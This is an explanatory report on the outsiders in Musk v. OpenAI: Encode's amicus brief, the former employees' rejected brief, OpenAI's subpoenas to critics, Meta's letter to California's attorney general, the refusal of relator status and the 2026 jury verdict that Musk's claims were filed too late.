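# Third parties in Musk v. OpenAI: amicus briefs, Meta and the state attorneys general

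## What was Musk suing over, and how could outsiders take part?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in federal court in August 2024 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of its other co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk argued that they had used money he gave to a charity to build a business for private gain. Among other things, he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from removing that business from the charity's control. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

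By then Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, had written to the court with the support of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher. Twelve former OpenAI employees had asked to do the same. Meta, which competes with OpenAI and with Musk's own AI company, had written to the attorney general of California, who was looking into OpenAI's plans along with the attorney general of Delaware. Some of these outsiders agreed with Musk about charity law without necessarily wanting him to win. Anyone can send a court a document, so it also matters which of their arguments a judge agreed to read.

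### From charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation headquartered in San Francisco ("the nonprofit"). Its founding documents commit it to funding AI research and technology for the public's benefit, and to open-sourcing that technology "when applicable". They also state that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Gonzalez Rogers relied on that wording in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

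A charity cannot sell shares, and AI research soon became expensive. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. The following year, the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest investors). Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of both organizations. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

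The third step was a proposal, published by OpenAI in December 2024, to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and run charitable programmes with the proceeds, but it would no longer have controlled the business. Much of the argument over the plan concerned the difference between holding shares and having control. Control of OpenAI meant the power to hold back a product or put safety ahead of revenue, and it is hard to say how much money would make up for losing that. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. The recapitalization it completed that October also made the business a PBC but left the nonprofit in control.

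### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and sued again on August 5 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case number 4:24-cv-04722). On November 14, he filed an amended complaint with 26 claims. The new plaintiffs were xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. The new defendants were Microsoft, Reid Hoffman (who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI), Deannah Templeton (a Microsoft employee who had held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board) and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California.

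Musk's lawyers wanted Bonta in the case as a fellow plaintiff. He had not answered, so they named him as a defendant, though nobody accused him of anything.

Some of the 26 claims had little to do with charity. For instance, xAI made an antitrust claim that OpenAI had told its investors not to fund competitors. Most of the claims dropped out of the case over the next year and a half. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the remaining claims in its favour without a trial. She declined, and in an April 2026 filing OpenAI (2026) listed four claims still set for trial against it and its executives: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. The two fraud claims were gone by the time the jury began work, leaving two claims against the OpenAI defendants and one against Microsoft, for aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust.

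A charitable trust is a legal duty to use given assets only for a stated charitable purpose. *In the hands of humans*, a Local News Matters report on the trial's last week, describes the test Gonzalez Rogers gave the jury. A donation can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk argued that he had given specifically for the safe development of AI, on an open-source basis and for nobody's enrichment. OpenAI argued that he had simply supported OpenAI.

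Musk had no signed gift agreement, and the evidence was mostly emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk threatened to stop funding them unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit company himself. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California put Musk's gifts at more than $44 million, while coverage of the trial gives $38 million.

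Musk's emails mattered because his claim rested on his own gifts. A state attorney general would not have needed them, because California courts hold a charitable corporation to the purposes in its founding documents, regardless of what any one donor intended, and OpenAI's were public.

Musk's lawyers based their claim of breach mainly on a 2023 deal in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and received a larger share of OpenAI's profits and valuable rights to its technology. They also said OpenAI had granted insiders large equity stakes, including Brockman's, worth about $30 billion. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit now held about $200 billion in assets, making it one of the richest charities in the world. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, end the for-profit structure, and award up to $150 billion in damages. Shortly before trial, he changed his request so that the damages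 would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called the change part of a "coordinated PR campaign" and objected that he had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued until then. The change brought his demands closer to what a public official enforcing a charity's duties would seek, which raised the question of why Musk, rather than such an official, should bring the case.

### Who may sue on a charity's behalf

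A court hears a claim only from someone with standing, which is the right to bring that claim. In most disputes, whoever lost the money sues. With a charity, it is harder to decide who should sue, because the donor no longer owns the money and the people the charity exists to help are members of the public, which in OpenAI's case means more or less everyone. The directors could sue in the charity's name, but they are often the people whose conduct is in question. If any citizen could sue, charities would spend a good part of their donations on lawyers. American states therefore leave these lawsuits mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who acts for the public.

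The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over OpenAI. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties, and the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can enforce them. Its headquarters and assets are in California, where the attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either could have gone to court to block a restructuring, so OpenAI had to satisfy both.

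Under California's statute on self-dealing by a charity's directors, the only other possible plaintiffs are the corporation itself (or a member suing in its name), a director, an officer, and a relator, who is a private person the attorney general permits to sue in the name of the state. Even they can sue only if the attorney general is also a party to the case, which explains why Musk's lawyers were so keen to have Bonta in it. Musk and Zilis had both left OpenAI, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that former members do not qualify.

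Musk had a better argument for standing on the charitable trust claim. If his gifts had created a trust, he was its settlor, the person who set it up. Under the traditional American rule, recorded in the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, settlors could not sue to enforce a charitable trust after giving the money. Under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, they can. (The Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers, and courts often follow them.) Gonzalez Rogers followed what she called the modern trend and found Musk's standing sufficient, but only for the purposes of the motion before her. The two sides were still arguing about his standing during the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations. This mattered because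 Musk relied on a statute that, as he read it, lets a donor sue when a charity has asked for gifts and then misused them.

### The ways in for everyone else

Someone without standing can still try to influence a case, usually through an amicus brief, a written argument offered to the court by someone who is not a party. Its author cannot call witnesses, demand documents or appeal. In a federal trial court, the author needs the judge's permission, called leave to file, or the judge will not consider the brief. Judges have wide discretion over whether to grant it. The forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that Gonzalez Rogers refused leave to the former OpenAI employees, so she did not consider their brief, though newspapers wrote about it.

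The federal government can take part in another way. A statute allows the Justice Department to send lawyers into any pending case to attend to the interests of the United States. It normally does so by filing a "statement of interest", which requires no one's permission, and it filed one on the antitrust claims in Musk's case. Law360 lists that statement among the case documents, alongside amicus briefs from Encode and Jennings and a motion by Bonta, California's attorney general, to dismiss Musk's claims against him. Jennings and Bonta, the two state officials with the most power over OpenAI, therefore both appeared in the lawsuit, but neither did so as a plaintiff.

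An outsider can also write to a regulator instead of the court, as Meta did when it wrote to Bonta in December 2024. Anyone can send such a letter without permission, though the regulator doesn't have to answer. But the regulator can demand documents from a charity and negotiate with it long before any trial.

Relator status offers a private person much more than any of this, because a relator is a full party and has the state's standing to sue. But the attorney general decides who gets it and can later take over the case or end it. Musk applied in California, and Bonta's office turned him down in 2025. An attorney general can also investigate, sue or strike an agreement in the state's own name, without waiting for any private lawsuit to end.

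### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers split it into a liability phase and then a remedies phase, and used an advisory jury for the first. A judge may follow or ignore an advisory jury's verdict. The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), and the first ones were about whether Musk had sued in time.

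The law gives a plaintiff a fixed period to sue, which here began when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Counting that period back from the dates he sued gives a cut-off date for each claim.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Date of suit | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
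| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

Musk could not win on a claim, however strong, if he had reason to know of it before its cut-off date. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 tweet in which Musk had written that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Local News Matters observed that the defendants had to be careful, because they were arguing both that Musk had known of the wrong for years and that there had been no wrong.

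Musk argued that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals with OpenAI had not troubled him, and that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only with the $10 billion investment of 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profits. FindLaw puts his discovery slightly earlier, in 2022, when he concluded that OpenAI was operating as a business with a $20 billion valuation. Either date would have been late enough for his claims to meet the filing deadline, if the jury had believed him.

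On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed every claim too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and dismissed the case against Microsoft as well. The jurors never reached the other questions on the verdict form. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). He was right, as nobody has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke one. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, still called the decision substantive, because in his view it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. That reads a lot into a verdict that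 decided only whether the claims were filed in time.

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his reason, that the decision would create "a precedent to loot charities". The appeal looks difficult because what Musk knew, and when, is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this difficulty on the day of the verdict when she remarked on the "substantial amount of evidence" behind the jury's answer. She had earlier refused twice to dismiss the case over timing, reasoning that a jury should hear the disputed facts.

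The advisory jury may complicate Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own findings, and the jury's unanimity would add moral support at most.

An appeal would also give outsiders another chance to be heard, under easier rules. In a federal appeals court, a state can file an amicus brief without permission, while a private group needs the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. As of early December 2026, published coverage shows no sign of a Ninth Circuit ruling or any amicus brief in the appeal, and Musk's announcement in May appears to be the latest reported step.

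## What did Encode and the former OpenAI employees tell the court, and did it listen?

Musk's lawyers tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring before any trial. On November 29, 2024, they asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from doing something until the court decides the case. They wanted her to stop OpenAI from taking any further step towards becoming a for-profit enterprise and from transferring any important assets. The other three requests concerned pressure on investors not to fund competitors, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's dealings with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake.

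Encode asked to be heard four weeks later, on December 27, a day after OpenAI published its plan. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the request about the restructuring, a limit included in the brief's title. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton did not. Law360 lists a separate opposition from Microsoft among the case documents. Gonzalez Rogers gave Encode leave to file anyway, so she could consider its arguments.

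### Encode's case for keeping the nonprofit in control

A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without an order, which side has more to lose, and what the public interest requires. Encode wrote only about the public interest. It had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman and Musk had promised each other, and its brief does not mention Musk's gifts.

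Encode first argued that the safety of AI is a public interest the court had to weigh. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, the public interest is relevant when an injunction would affect people beyond the parties, and Encode thought this one would affect everybody. It pointed out that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited polls, including a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. The polls are weaker evidence than Encode wanted, because people can worry about AI without having any view on whether a charity or a company should control OpenAI.

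Encode tried to close that gap by comparing directors' duties under Delaware law. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity, so on Encode's reading its directors must put safe AI first. A PBC's directors must weigh such an aim against profit, and under section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute, a stated public benefit gives them no duty to the public. A director who chose profit over caution would therefore breach his duty at a charity but might not at a PBC.

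The difference is slightly narrower than Encode suggested. Ordinary people cannot sue a charity's directors either, and must rely on an attorney general. Under OpenAI's plan, the attorneys general would have kept their power over the nonprofit, but the nonprofit would no longer have run the business.

Encode gave two examples of what the public would lose. One was a promise in OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles on its website. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. AGI means AI that can handle as wide a variety of tasks as a person can. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally keep that promise. A PBC possibly could, since its directors may give up some profit for the public benefit, but the public would have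 no way to make them do so. The promise was never easy to enforce against the nonprofit either, because OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious enough.

The other, more concrete example comes from old text messages that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier to show that Musk once wanted a for-profit company. In one from October 2022, Altman defended the capped-profit structure partly on the grounds that it "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A nonprofit that only held shares in the business could not cancel other shareholders' equity.

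### Can a charity sell control of AGI?

Encode ended its brief by arguing that the nonprofit's control over the business is itself a charitable asset, and that no price could be high enough for it. OpenAI had warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If they were right, cash or shares would be poor compensation for the power to decide how AGI was built.

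Buyers regularly pay extra for control of a company, but Encode cited no case in which a court had found a charity's asset too valuable to sell. Charities sell land, hospitals and businesses, and the legal test is mostly whether they got a fair price and will use the money for the same purpose. Encode also had to accept OpenAI's predictions as true. The charter's promise to stop competing assumes that somebody else might build AGI first. In that case the nonprofit would control one competitor among several, which would be very valuable but could still be priced.

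A narrower version of the argument is stronger. The nonprofit exists to make sure that this technology benefits the public, so money can replace control only if it buys as much influence over the outcome. A charity that sells a hospital can use the money to build another. The nonprofit could have used the proceeds of a sale to fund a great deal of safety research, but not to hold back a dangerous OpenAI product.

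The argument that control was not for sale at any price was also awkward for Musk, because it ruled out his own bid. On February 10, 2025, he and a group of other buyers offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI put the offer before the court as evidence that Musk did not believe his own case. Gonzalez Rogers said she did not need to consider the offer, but added that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

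### What Hinton did

Encode (2024) announced the brief in a press release that included supporting statements from Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither signed the brief. Hinton said that OpenAI had made promises about safety and received tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it discard all of that when it became inconvenient "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". Russell said the nonprofit's board would be giving up "the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk".

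Neither statement is in the brief, and neither man mentioned Musk. Hinton was publicly backing Encode's position, which is different from giving evidence to the court or taking Musk's side. (Both men later signed an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported in April 2025.)

### The ruling of March 4, 2025

The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four of Musk's requests. On the restructuring, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of success a "toss-up" because his emails suggested that a trust existed but did not settle the question. She made the rest of the test depend on that question too. She wrote that preventing a breach would be in the public interest if a trust "was indeed created".

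Encode had argued instead that the public interest followed from the dangers of AI and the nonprofit's legal duties, whatever Musk's emails meant. Gonzalez Rogers partly agreed. She looked at the nonprofit's founding documents and accepted that an injunction would benefit the public if a for-profit structure put their aims at risk. But Musk was suing over a trust that he said his gifts had created, and if there was no trust, there was no breach for her to prevent. Encode's brief could not solve this problem, because an amicus cannot add a claim to someone else's lawsuit.

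The judge did not cite Encode's brief, and AI safety played no part in her reasoning. The irreparable harm she identified was financial, and she wrote that it arises when a nonprofit uses public money to pay for its own conversion into a for-profit. Musk's lawyers had made this argument at the hearing, when they discussed tax deductions for donors. The argument is closer to what Hinton said in the press release than to anything in the brief.

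In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who raises serious questions can sometimes get an injunction without showing that he will probably win, if the other factors are strongly in his favour. Gonzalez Rogers described that rule but did not explain why a toss-up failed to meet it. She may have thought that the other factors could not make up for uncertainty about a fact they all depended on.

The judge denied Musk's motion but offered him an early trial, citing the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". She was prepared to hear the trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025 if the parties put everything else on hold. She expected that the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Nothing in her order connects her concern for the public interest with Encode.

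The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that a director's resignation does not by itself end a claim about overlapping boards. They took no position on Musk's facts or his motion. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's request concerning the boards because Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board before his side made the claim, so there had never been a live claim for their departure to end. She did not cite the agencies.

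### Twelve former employees

On April 11, 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked for leave to file an amicus brief for twelve former OpenAI employees, who could describe what the company had told its staff. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, names them as Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, and together their time at the company spanned 2018 to 2024.

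By then OpenAI and Microsoft had asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss Musk's claims. The former employees wrote to oppose dismissal, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). Their main point, quoted by NBC San Diego, was that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

The former employees said that nonprofit control had been a condition of their working at OpenAI. As evidence of what OpenAI had promised, they cited its charter and Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* also reports their allegation that OpenAI used its structure to win over candidates who worried about safety, and that some of these candidates turned down Google or Anthropic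 as a result. Like Encode, the former employees cited the promise to stop competing. They predicted that shareholders in control of the business would instead want to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration about Altman. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, and then documents with his signature emerged. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees and was probably insincere about the charter too. Markov called the charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people.

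Markov was in a position to know what Altman told the staff. His view that the charter was a deception all along deserves less weight, because he inferred it from a separate episode. He had interests on both sides. He worked for one of OpenAI's competitors, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, which would lose value if Musk won. He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". That is believable as an account of his motives, though the brief did ask the judge to let Musk's lawsuit go ahead.

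OpenAI did not respond to the allegations about Altman. It said "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and added that xAI used the PBC structure, as did Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. But the former employees had objected to the nonprofit losing control, not to its being abolished, and neither xAI nor Anthropic had started out under a charity's control.

### Why the judge accepted one brief and refused the other

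Gonzalez Rogers rejected the former employees' proposed brief on May 1, 2025. In a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve.

The judge did not compare the former employees' brief with Encode's, but the stage of the case explains much of the difference in how she treated them. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim, so more facts in the plaintiff's favour do not help her decide. Encode had written about the injunction, where the public interest is part of the test.

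The kind of material in each brief also mattered, although the difference was not clear-cut. Encode cited polls as well as statutes, and the former employees relied on the charter as well as their own memories. But Encode's facts about OpenAI were nearly all public statements by the company or Altman, while the former employees described what they had seen and heard inside the company. OpenAI cannot cross-examine an amicus brief. If Musk wanted the court to hear the former employees' accounts, his lawyers could call them as witnesses.

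In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's false advertising claim against OpenAI because nothing showed that he had relied on its public statements. He had helped write the founding announcement himself. The former employees had taken jobs because of what OpenAI said, but they were not plaintiffs, and their belief in those statements did not prove that Musk had believed them too.

The judge let the charitable trust claim go ahead anyway, along with the claims for fraud and unjust enrichment. The former employees got most of what they had asked for, even though she did not consider their brief.

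### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents, to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. In a federal civil case, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena to an outsider without asking the judge first. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI addressed one to Encode and another to Calvin. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said that he and his organization had also received subpoenas.

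OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Calvin said none existed, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI also asked for all of his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety and transparency that was still under debate. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

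Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a standard way of gathering information in a lawsuit. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor, because Encode had supported Musk in court and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also said it was trying to preserve evidence. Calvin replied that Encode, which had three full-time employees, took no money from Musk, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

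OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. It had countersued him in April, alleging that he was using bad-faith tactics to slow its business, and secret payments from him to its critics would have supported that claim. Encode had told the court that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but it had not said who funded Encode itself. OpenAI had much less apparent reason to ask for Calvin's messages about a state bill or the names of journalists. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

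Encode refused to hand over any documents. To enforce its subpoena, OpenAI would have to ask a court, and Calvin said in October that Encode had heard nothing more from the company. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for, at least for a time. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

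## Could Musk represent the public, as Meta told California?

OpenAI's subpoena to Encode mentioned Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, had taken Musk's side. On December 12, 2024, Meta wrote to Bonta and urged him to stop OpenAI's restructuring. While Encode's brief, filed two weeks later, supported one of Musk's requests to the court, Meta supported Musk himself, telling Bonta that he and Zilis were "qualified and well positioned" to represent the interests of Californians.

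### Meta's case against the restructuring

Meta's main accusation was that OpenAI wanted to "flout the law by taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity", as quoted in Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*. Meta also asked Bonta to look into OpenAI's past practices as a nonprofit.

Meta then warned that other start-ups would copy OpenAI and be "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable". The reasoning, according to Jaiswal in *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*, was that people who backed a nonprofit would get the same profits as ordinary investors, as well as tax write-offs.

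That does not fit OpenAI's backers very well. Someone who gives to a charity can deduct the gift from taxable income but gets no shares, while someone who buys shares gets no deduction. Musk gave millions, and in 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new for-profit arm. Microsoft put in far more, but as an investor.

Meta had a better argument about the technology. According to the judge's later *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all of its employees, to the for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019. Donors had helped pay for that work with tax-deductible gifts, so if investors then got the benefit of it for less than it was worth, taxpayers had subsidized them.

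So a lot depends on what the nonprofit is paid. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said in response to Meta that any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake". If it did, other founders would have little reason to copy OpenAI, because they would have to pay their charities for what those charities had built. But Taylor was referring to the stake the nonprofit held in 2024. He did not address whether it had received a fair price in 2019, or what it would lose by giving up control.

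Meta stood to gain if OpenAI's restructuring failed or was even delayed. As of April 2025, OpenAI had to finish restructuring within the year to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The two companies were also competing for staff. Meta could still be right about charitable assets, and Bonta could check that argument against OpenAI's documents and accounts. Its recommendation of Musk deserves less weight, because Meta was asking Bonta to trust its judgment of a person whose own AI company would also benefit from a delay.

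Musk's lawyers had trouble keeping the two interests apart. At the injunction hearing in early February 2025, they first described the harm as OpenAI's "competitive advantage" from using tax-subsidized money to develop technology. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers rephrased this as a complaint about the misuse of tax deductions, and the lawyers agreed.

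Californians also already had a representative in Attorney General Bonta. In October 2025, he said his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). By that account, the investigation began well before Meta wrote to him.

### Why Bonta's office turned Musk down

Musk had tried to bring California into the case by naming Bonta as a defendant and by applying, with Zilis, for relator status, which would have let them sue in the state's name.

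MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge at the end of January 2025 to dismiss him from the case. He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court, and argued that Musk had not stated a claim against him. He took no position on whether OpenAI was breaking the law.

The relator application was still pending on March 4, when Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the injunction. She dismissed the self-dealing claim in the same order, partly because neither Musk nor Zilis had relator status.

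Bonta's office refused the application on April 14. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes her main objection, "that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". Noble added that a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought". OpenAI gave the judge a copy the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

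Two months earlier, OpenAI's board had rejected Musk's $97.4 billion bid. Musk was offering to pay for the assets, but a buyer wants a low price, and whoever represents a charity should want a high one. If he had also represented the public, he would have been on both sides of any sale to him.

Musk's lawyer replied on April 15 that Bonta's office had misunderstood the bid. Reuters reported that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. In a court filing the same day, his lawyers said Bonta's decision not to join the suit "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the group of investors behind the offer (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*).

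The reply makes Musk's position consistent. He could think the assets should stay with the charity and still want to bid if the charity was going to sell them anyway. But he still had a personal stake, because OpenAI, xAI's competitor, would find it harder to raise money if he won the lawsuit, and he hoped to be the buyer if OpenAI sold the assets.

Musk's lawyer also pointed out that labor groups, charities and former OpenAI employees opposed the restructuring. Their opposition was evidence of public concern, but it didn't make Musk the right person to represent them.

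OpenAI's own description of the bid fits poorly with Noble's reasoning. In counterclaims filed five days before her letter, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "pretending to represent the public" and called his offer a "sham" meant to disrupt its business. If Musk never intended to buy the assets, the offer is poor evidence that he wanted them for himself. A sham offer would still have been a good reason to refuse him, because someone who makes a fake offer to hurt a competitor is poorly suited to represent the state.

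OpenAI also alleged that in 2017 Musk had demanded a majority stake in a proposed for-profit company and control of its board, explaining that he needed $80 billion to build a self-sustaining colony on Mars. He later proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his electric car company. The judge's January 2026 order also mentions the Tesla proposal, but adds that Musk insisted throughout those discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

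Musk's lawyers told Gonzalez Rogers that Noble's decision was not final. They said they would ask Bonta's office to reconsider and might challenge the decision in state court, MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025) reports. By June the office had refused again. "There is no statutory basis for reconsideration," Noble wrote in a letter, adding that she was replying only "as a courtesy". OpenAI filed that letter with the court too, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

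### Suing over his own gift

Six weeks before Noble's first refusal, Gonzalez Rogers had written in a footnote that Musk had sufficient standing as a donor for his injunction motion. The two decisions were about different kinds of lawsuit, so they don't necessarily conflict.

A relator sues in the state's name, with the attorney general's permission, to enforce duties that a charity owes to the public. A donor needs no such permission to sue in his own name over the terms of his own gift. Noble therefore counted Musk's personal stake against him, while the judge counted it in his favour because he could not have sued as a donor without one.

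OpenAI challenged Musk's standing again before the trial, and on January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers confirmed her earlier view. Until 1964, she wrote, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court decided in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, could also sue. The court saw no reason why private lawsuits should not supplement the attorney general's work. It wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it was mainly worried about lawsuits by the general public.

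A 2005 case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, was closer to Musk's. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the donor's terms. The donor sued after UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

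The UCLA case helps Musk argue that he may sue, but it helps him less in showing that he had anything to enforce, because the donor in that case had written terms, while Musk had emails.

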